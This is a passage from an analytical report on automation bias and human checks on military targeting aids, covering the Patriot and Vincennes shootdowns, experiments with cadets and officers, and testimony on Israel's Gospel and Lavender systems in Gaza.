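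The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the accidents as a chain of human and machine failures in which gaps in several safeguards happened to coincide. It said the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were badly suited to the mission, and recommended giving operators more control over firing. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had secured a robust fix.

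John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades. After the shootdowns he joined the laboratory's "Patriot Vigilance" project, which set out to examine how disciplined and alert the operators had been. The team eventually covered twenty years of the system's history and warned against putting too much of the blame on the operators.

In 2006 Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares criticised the Army's air-defence training for relying on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement. Hawley later described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He concluded that a semi-automatic system works like a fully automatic one if its crew lacks adequate training. The crew still has to order the launch, but will nearly always order it if they don't know enough to question how the system has labelled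 the target.

### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on testimony and the ship's data tapes. The radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Within about three minutes, the crew heard it identified over the internal voice circuits as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away.

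The aircraft did not turn. When it was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire against his air-warfare adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no fighter radar signals to match the report. He gave the order to fire when the aircraft was about nine miles away. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

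Some of the procedures the *Vincennes* crew used to check an unknown aircraft worked badly against an airliner. The crew sent warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but the wording did not make clear which aircraft they were calling. They also illuminated the contact with the ship's fire-control radar. A fighter pilot may notice this and turn away, but airliners do not normally carry the equipment to detect it. An airline crew not listening on the distress frequency would have kept flying, as an attacker would.

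Recent experience also gave the crew reason to expect a fighter. US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, the Navy had also revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

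### What Aegis displayed and what the crew reported

A common account of the shootdown is that Aegis gave the crew correct information and they rejected it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988, from leaked findings, that the investigation had blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. Kahn and colleagues go further, citing a 2018 magazine article for the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing and that the crew did not seem to recognise this.

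The Navy's investigation found that Aegis measured the airliner's movements correctly but did not identify it as an airliner. Identifying aircraft was the crew's job. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another.

The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. Its transponder replied to Aegis's own IFF queries with one code, 6760 in Mode III, which the control tower at Bandar Abbas had assigned. The correct data made an airliner more likely but did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes.

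The F-14 label came from an identification supervisor at a separate IFF console. He saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The crew then entered that label into the system. The reply appeared only once and probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The console picks up replies from a chosen distance, and the supervisor had set it to the area of the airport. This setting did not follow the airliner, so he would have had to keep adjusting it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions that morning also let signals travel further than normal.

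The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct information until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept track of the air picture, began reporting over the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Three other crew members supported him, but the investigators could not tell whether they had done so independently. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him, and later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data. The ship's large tactical displays could not show live altitude.

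Navy doctors who studied the testimony suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack misperceive evidence that does not fit that expectation. Ding reports that later researchers disputed this and pointed to information overload and awkward displays instead.

The *Vincennes* accident is weak evidence about what happens when a service teaches its crews to be sceptical of automation, although Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of bias against automation. The investigation doesn't describe anyone refusing a machine's recommendation, because Aegis made none about the type of aircraft. The crew put too much faith in a single electronic reply early on, and at the end relied on what a colleague said instead of the correct number on a screen.

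The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive because the aircraft was close, silent and heading for the ship. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept its first designation, "unidentified assumed hostile", and would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, the standing rule for unknown aircraft did more to cause the shootdown than the false identification did.

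### How the Army and the Navy governed similar automation

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show that organisations can shape automation bias. They argue that the Army favoured reliance on the machine by making automatic engagement the default, teaching crews drills and encouraging them to fire early. The Navy, in their view, preferred to rely on people. Several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship help identify a single track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also warns them in its training material that the equipment can fail.

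They conclude that doctrine, training and certification can embed automation bias or reduce it, but that neither approach prevents every accident. The Patriot evidence fits well with the claim that these can embed bias. A manual, a training course and a wartime reputation for success all encouraged automation bias in the crews, whom Hawley had studied closely.

The paper's argument about the Navy is weaker. The training manual it quotes dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it cannot show what the ship's crew had learned. Under the manual's rules, sailors treat a contact as an enemy if time is short and they cannot get a correct IFF reply, so even a crew that distrusts its equipment would end up firing. The paper also says little about certification in either service.

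The Navy's investigation contains better evidence on certification. The *Vincennes* held the highest readiness ratings for personnel and training, although it had missed two of the usual preparatory exercises because it left early for the Gulf. Rogers had certified all his officers for their stations, but the officer coordinating air defence that morning had not finished the formal qualification for the post. He was there because Rogers had moved his most experienced air-warfare officer to a seat beside his own. Crist judged that this decision was tactically sound but removed a second check on reports from the operators below, a loss that was not recorded in the certifications.

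The comparison also mixes several differences. Patriot crews had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, whereas the *Vincennes* crew was watching a busy commercial air corridor during a gun battle. Both services had fatal accidents, and Kahn and colleagues give no rate of correct and incorrect engagements for either, so their comparison cannot show which approach is safer. It does support the claim that services can give crews quite different instructions about when to trust similar automation.

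### Ding's case against the software process

Ding looks for the cause much earlier, when the Pentagon orders software and contractors write it. For decades the Pentagon used a "waterfall" process: officials fixed the requirements, then a contractor designed, built and tested the system. Operators had little influence until near the end, when changing the basic design was slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, leaves some dangers undiscovered, and often leaves known dangers uncorrected.

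Ding's main source on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, a Vietnam veteran who worked as an engineer at RCA, the main contractor, in the mid-1970s. Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and how fast. Without this, operators under fire had to work it out themselves by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. His managers refused, and Jaffe acknowledged that they had some good reasons, including limited screen space and radar measurements that might have made the rate unreliable. He told Ding in 2023 that the Navy would review a long requirements document and then come back for one meeting of a few hours.

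Crowe's endorsement independently supports this argument. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended more work on its displays and suggested looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators when it released the findings.

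Another possible software fault concerns track numbers, the labels a radar system gives to the objects it follows. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who re-examined the evidence in 1992, proposed that Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with 4131, the number another US ship was using for it. The old number then passed to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the descending Navy aircraft's data. This would explain why several people were convinced that the airliner was descending, but it remains a reconstruction. The Navy's executive summary uses only 4131 for the airliner.

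For Patriot, Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who regarded the acquisition process as the biggest obstacle to safer performance in Iraq. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding also cites a Patriot failure from the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error grew the longer the computer ran, and a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they did not rush to release it because they wrongly assumed that crews routinely restarted their computers more often.

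Hawley's work supports both explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite him on training and trust, while Ding cites him on design. Hawley and Mares traced the crews' apparent failings to concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. Three of these groups build the system and three decide how soldiers use it. Before the war, testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The developers did not correct this and the Army did not include it in operator training, though either step might have saved the Tornado.

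Ding's argument has the same weakness as the Army–Navy comparison because he mostly studies accidents. The waterfall process was common across the Pentagon, so it also produced software that never contributed to a disaster. His contrasting case is a flight-planning tool that Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, developed in close contact with its users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, Kessel Run's engineers fixed loading problems within twelve hours. But the tool scheduled aircraft rather than identifying targets, and the operation lasted only seventeen days.

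His account of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* suggests how the two explanations fit together. The ship collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its crew found the touch-screen steering controls confusing and regularly disabled them. The captain had become used to running the navigation system in backup mode, which removed some built-in safeguards. Poor design had given the crew a reason to adopt a risky routine, and that routine created a further danger.

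The display design on the *Vincennes* made the mistake easier but did not force it, because the correct altitude was available on two consoles. In the Patriot cases, the crews had bad data, very little time and training that discouraged questions. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better in those cases. He may be right about the Tornado, since the crew had only one minute before firing, but Army leaders had chosen both the default mode and the drills.

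### Were these overrides?

Under the test for override, the *Vincennes* shootdown is best understood as individual error in a fragile organisation. The crew was responsible for identifying the aircraft and the captain, Rogers, for deciding whether to fire, and he exercised real judgement when he held off at 20 miles. His adviser then failed to check a report that he could have verified at a glance. Rogers habitually relied on spoken reports instead of his own readout, but he had authority over how his ship fought, and the published findings contain no written rule requiring him to look at it. Crowe later recommended that senior officers confirm important reports such as a change of altitude, which suggests that the requirement had not been clear before. Most of the rules of engagement remain secret, so a stricter rule may have existed.

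Patriot comes closer to meeting the conditions. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, a person had to authorise the launch, and Hawley's account suggests that, because of how crews were trained, this approval had little effect. The first two conditions may therefore be met. The third is harder to judge, because the Army never withdrew the operator's authority to refuse, but its training and manuals discouraged its use. The crews' trust in the machine came from official instruction, not from the unofficial practical drift that preceded the Black Hawk shootdown, so responsibility lies mainly with the people who set the default and designed the course.

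An investigator would need to know the exact rule for confirming a launch before calling the Tornado case an override. If the rule required the crew to verify the computer's classification, they failed to check it meaningfully. If it required only an order to fire, they complied fully, and the rule itself was an inadequate safeguard.

### Evidence missing from accident inquiries

Like Snook's study of the Black Hawk shootdown, these inquiries start from a failure and contain little about the days when the same routine worked. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's air traffic control centre in one week in July 1988, and the *Vincennes* had been in the region for about six weeks. Without knowing how often crews misreported an altitude and corrected it in time, nobody can estimate how dangerous their habits were. Experiments can measure such error rates, but they are less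 realistic.

An inquiry's terms also limit the causes it can find. The U.S. Department of Defense report describes the crew's training and actions in detail but, by Ding's count, never mentions RCA. Ding says boards staffed by military operators tend to avoid the procurement process because they do not want to implicate senior officials. A report by the General Accounting Office, as the GAO was then called, is more useful here because its staff finished their interviews in March 1988, before Flight 655 was shot down. It found that Aegis crews in trials could often predict when and from which direction a test attack would come.

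Memory was unreliable even when witnesses were sincere. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's finding that it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The ship's report after the engagement had also contradicted its tapes. Investigators could use the tapes to establish what the radar had measured and correct the altitude, but they could not extract the data from the display system that served the captain and his closest advisers. They had to rely partly on testimony for what was on those officers' screens.

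## Experiments on how military users take machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice, because the researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Accident investigators rarely learn how often this happens without causing harm. Researchers have run such experiments on the public, officer cadets and Israeli military personnel, and have asked senior US officers what would make them trust a military AI tool.

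The tests look for two opposite errors. One is automation bias, which also includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The other is algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is right. Each error needs its own denominator:

automation-bias rate = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice given

algorithm-aversion rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given to people whose own answer was wrong

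Someone who ignores every recommendation shows no automation bias and total algorithm aversion, so either rate is misleading on its own.

### The nine-country experiment

The West Point study's design comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

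Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and some features were partly or completely hidden in the image.

After answering, the participant usually saw a recommendation from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The participant read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was "still undergoing testing", and could then keep the first answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct, so about half of it was wrong.

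People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, their likelihood of changing depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and two quiz questions into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Under this explanation, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners trust it too much, and experienced people know when to check it.

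The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance rather than error. The evidence at its upper end is also thin, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to do the task differently. Testing that assumption required military participants.

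### The West Point study

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks, and 236 completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

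The researchers saw reasons to expect either result. Officers who feel pressure to decide quickly or are very aware of their own limits might rely too much on a machine. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they can expect to use such tools in combat.

The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which a participant could confirm the right answer by looking carefully.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
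|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials analysed | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of trials analysed | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |

Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference in either group. The overall rates of changing answers in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high as those in its text, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact levels.

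Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. They interpret the cadets' response to the labels as well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. The experiment shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, but it doesn't show whether they could tell a good tool from a bad one by using it.

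### Checking the denominators

The table gives two rates for following wrong advice because each is calculated from a different total. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which should produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560. Both are close to the published totals of 516 and 1,592, so those totals must include trials with both right and wrong advice.

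People can follow wrong advice only in trials where the AI is wrong. If the half of the trials with correct advice is excluded, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials, or 7.8%, and the public made 143 in about 796, or 18%. These rates are almost the same as the regression estimates because the regression also uses only trials in which the AI was wrong, though it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The higher pair of figures better measures how often people follow a machine that is mistaken.

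The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 errors and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%. The public's interval, 15.0% to 21.3%, does not overlap with theirs.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Halving the totals in the same way implies that both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice they received, which is implausibly high. Kahn and colleagues probably counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms. The paper describes a filter that keeps only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large to have been filtered this way.

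In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If cadets did as well in the test rounds, they would already have been right in 77 of every 100 trials where the advice was correct, and all 77 would count as aversion however much they trusted the tool. The near-equal aversion rates of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore do not show that the groups were equally averse. The paper's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias depends on the same count. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. They also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion, but the Navy's findings do not support that interpretation.

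The finding on automation bias still holds after this correction. Cadets probably started with more right answers, and so had more chances to abandon one, yet they abandoned fewer.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works, but the researchers compared two existing groups without training either. The groups differed in many ways besides military education. The cadets were 72% male, against 43% of the public sample, and more of them studied science or engineering. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. The public sample also came from nine countries.

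The regression offers little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Participants with a stronger AI background made no fewer errors once the regression controlled for their group. However, it tested only for a linear relationship, so it would miss a curve like the one in the nine-country survey.

The cadets' attitudes may be part of the explanation. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. They were both more worried than the public about AI's dangers and more enthusiastic about its benefits. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training played a role, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants and mid-career officers, who do much of the work in a targeting cell, might respond differently.

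### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate a series of imaginary products whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

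The versions differed in nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, how it was regulated, and which other countries used it. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference.

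The sample was small. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier account of the survey, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the officers as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. A follow-up with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities, found that they were more trusting than the senior officers. They were more willing to accept a less accurate tool, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. This seems to conflict with the scepticism at West Point, though the surveys asked different questions.

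Lushenko asked officers about a tool but did not observe them using one. His respondents also knew how many civilians the technology would kill, whereas an officer who approves a strike has only an estimate, which may come from the software itself. The survey suggests that officers value human control and would object to a tool that openly removed it. They would find less to object to in a routine that kept human control in name but made it ineffective.

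### A replica of a targeting tool

The experiments closest to real targeting work are Israeli. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments on a detailed replica of a real AI-DSS used for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Their aversion was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It decreased when the software had "explainable AI" features, which give users reasons for its output.

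This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers accept whatever a screen shows them. It also agrees with Lushenko's finding that civilian deaths strongly affect officers' trust. But an officer who refuses a recommended strike because it would kill many civilians may be applying the law of war, regardless of whether they trust the software, and the refusal is an error only if the recommendation was right.

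Explanations make users accept more recommendations, which helps only if those recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

### One person, ten aircraft and no procedure

The West Point cadets acted alone, with no quota to meet, no superior waiting for an answer and no SOP. Half of them finished the survey within 12 minutes. An experiment that short cannot detect practical drift, which developed over three years before the Black Hawk shootdown. The experiment also had nothing like the default mode and drills that Kahn and colleagues blamed for overreliance on Patriot in their 2024 report.

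The advice was also no better than guessing, since it was wrong half the time on a two-way question, so users had good reason to ignore it. Targeting staff would presumably use a far more accurate tool. The West Point paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 300 correct labels in a row may therefore be more likely than a cadet to accept a wrong one.

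The order of steps in the experiment was a good procedure that also protected participants. They had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice, and the screen reminded them of that answer before they made their final choice. In Maven, by contrast, the software can draw its box before the analyst has formed a view. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a further danger, in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows a commander a single "best" target. Even a commander who doubts that target cannot weigh options the system never showed.

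The experiment also left out errors of omission, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice. Such errors matter a great deal in targeting, where software gives no warning about a clinic missing from the no-strike list.

In other respects a real targeting cell may be safer than the laboratory. A cadet with ten seconds to decide cannot telephone a regional specialist, ask for another image or hand the file to a colleague. A cell's routines can allow for all of these, so experiments on people working alone may overstate how often a well-organised team would make errors.

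Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that individual bias is only part of the problem. If an SOP tells staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, they write, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up the organisation, not from the operator's automation bias. But an instruction to trust the machine can be right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make it safe.

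Under the test for override, an SOP that drops a required check counts as a policy change only if its author had authority to waive that check.

### An experiment with teams

Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of standard operating procedures in laboratory experiments with teams. Such an experiment could give every team the same tool and target files, and vary only the procedure.

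Each team might have three members of a targeting staff: an analyst, a second analyst who checks the file, and an officer who approves or refuses the target. Over several days they would work through 200 files. The tool would mislabel 20 of them, for example by calling a clinic a warehouse, and in each case a separate recent image would contain evidence of the mistake.

Half the teams would follow a standard operating procedure in which the second analyst sees the tool's label, confirms that the imagery is recent and initials the file. In the other half, the second analyst would have to identify the building from the separate image before seeing the label. Some teams in each half would also have an hourly quota and a superior who praised high output. The software would record whether anyone opened the image and for how long.

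The main result would be the wrong-approval rate:

wrong-approval rate = mislabelled files approved ÷ mislabelled files presented

A team that approved 4 of its 20 mislabelled files would have a wrong-approval rate of 20%. The researchers would also need to count how many of the 180 correct files each team refused, since a team could avoid every wrong approval by refusing every file.

The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose that the independent check cuts the wrong-approval rate from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 196 mislabelled files under each SOP if every decision were independent. But decisions by the same team tend to resemble one another. With 20 mislabelled files per team and a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes, the requirement grows by a factor of

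1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That gives about 568 files, or 29 teams, for each SOP. The experiment would need 174 people, fewer than the number of cadets who took part at West Point. It would need more people to precisely measure the separate effect of the quota.

If the teams that followed the label-first SOP approved more mislabelled files, the procedure would be at fault. If teams with the independent check did well on the first day but gradually stopped opening the image and made more wrong approvals, that would be practical drift. If only the teams with a quota stopped opening the image, that would support Krasner and Welch's view that staff do what their leaders want. If a few people made most of the errors under both SOPs, individual bias would be the better explanation.

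People who know that researchers are recording their work will probably skip fewer steps than an unobserved night shift would. If they still drifted from procedure within a few days, that would be strong evidence that drift occurs in ordinary work, but finding no drift would be weak evidence about a unit that had used the same tool for a year.

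## Testimony on Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

The Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took some 250 hostages. In the war that followed, Israeli intelligence staff used AI-DSS to find targets in Gaza at a pace no experiment has tried to reproduce. Most of what outsiders know about how carefully staff checked the results comes from soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and from the military's replies. The witnesses say that checks shrank under the pressure of work, but also that commanders loosened the rules. Their testimony could therefore point to an override of procedure or to a change of policy.

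### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender marks people, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute that studies the Mediterranean region. Staff analyse the resulting files before any strike.

Dwoskin (2024) describes Gospel in a Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. The system combines the results of hundreds of algorithms and lets soldiers search "the pool", a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging when they buried a rocket. Gospel returns the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or launcher, an analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds the target to the "target bank", the military's list of researched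 targets.

Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the AI system produced 100 a day. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said that it had used AI to select many of them.

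The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says that Gospel only makes recommendations. In a statement quoted in Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, it said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. Such a match is reassuring only if the person made the identification independently.

Three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Staff set the score above which a person counts as a suspected militant, so they can lengthen the list of suspects by lowering it. A separate program called Where's Daddy? tracked marked people and alerted a targeting officer when one of them arrived home.

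The IDF disputes this description. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, gives some support to the military's account. Its 16 sources on this point described Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses.

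In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine that compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He does not name Lavender in the published quotations. A program that scored people and stored the results could fit both his description and the military's, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's broader denial.

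### The +972 report and the military's replies

The best-known testimony appeared on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, all of whom had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. He identifies some by an initial, including B., a senior officer who used Lavender, and A., who served in a target operations room. The full report, reprinted by Transcend Media Service (*‘Lavender’*, 2024), also describes how staff estimated civilian harm and what they did after a strike.

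| Claim | Who made it | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants | Four of the six officers | It is a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack |
| About two weeks into the war, the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence | Officers, number not given | Directives require an analyst to verify each target independently |
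| For junior targets, staff checked only that the person was male, which took about 20 seconds | Officers, number not given, for the check; B. for the time | The same: independent verification is compulsory |
| Staff knew that about 10% of the people marked were not militants | B. and others, number not given | The IDF does not use AI to identify terrorists |
| Superiors shouted "Bring us more targets", and staff lowered the threshold on slow days | B. | No specific reply |
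| Staff could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different figures | Commanders assess every strike individually, not by category |
| Staff stopped checking whom a strike on a junior target had killed | Officers, number not given | The IDF investigates exceptional incidents |

The officers described what they did, and the military replied mainly by describing what its directives require, so both accounts could be true. To rebut the testimony, the military would have to show that staff followed the directives.

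### What the 20 seconds and the 10% measure

The 20-second figure comes from B., who said that he spent that long on each target "at this stage", listened for a male or female voice, and did dozens of targets a day. A marked man could then be bombed "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The figure therefore covers only the check on who the target was, not the time spent locating him or estimating how many civilians were with him. But no later step in B.'s account would have shown whether the target was a civilian.

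Staff listened for a woman's voice because Hamas's military wing has no women, so hearing one meant that the machine had made a mistake. This check could catch cases where a militant's wife had his phone, but not the mistake B. thought most common, in which the militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

The 10% figure comes from intelligence staff, who manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. A sample of 300, for example, would give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the 10% error rate had held across all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

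The accuracy rate found in the sample probably did not hold. The sample tested Lavender at whatever threshold staff were using at the time, and lowering the threshold adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants. B. said a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correctly identified.

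Staff also lost a way to notice a fall in accuracy. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. Transcend Media Service reprints testimony that staff dropped this step for junior targets to save time. B. said the statistical approach had "proven itself", but without such checks he could not have known whether the original 90% accuracy figure still applied.

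### Changes in the rules

In December 2024, The Washington Post and The New York Times published investigations with more sources. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Times spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. It also reviewed dozens of military records and confirmed the orders with officers who knew their contents.

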